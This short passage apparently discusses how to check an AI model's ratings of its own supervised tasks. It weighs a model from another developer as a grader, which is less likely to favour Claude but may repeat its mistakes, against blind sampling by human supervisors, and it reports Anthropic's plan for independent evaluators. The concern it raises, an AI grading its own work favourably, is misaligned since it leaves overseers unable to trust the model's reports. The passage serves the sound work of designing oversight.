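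A model from another developer would be less likely to favour Claude, but it might still repeat Claude's mistakes. The people who supervised the tasks could provide a stronger check by rating a sample without seeing Claude's ratings. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, whose work will include monitoring key metrics.
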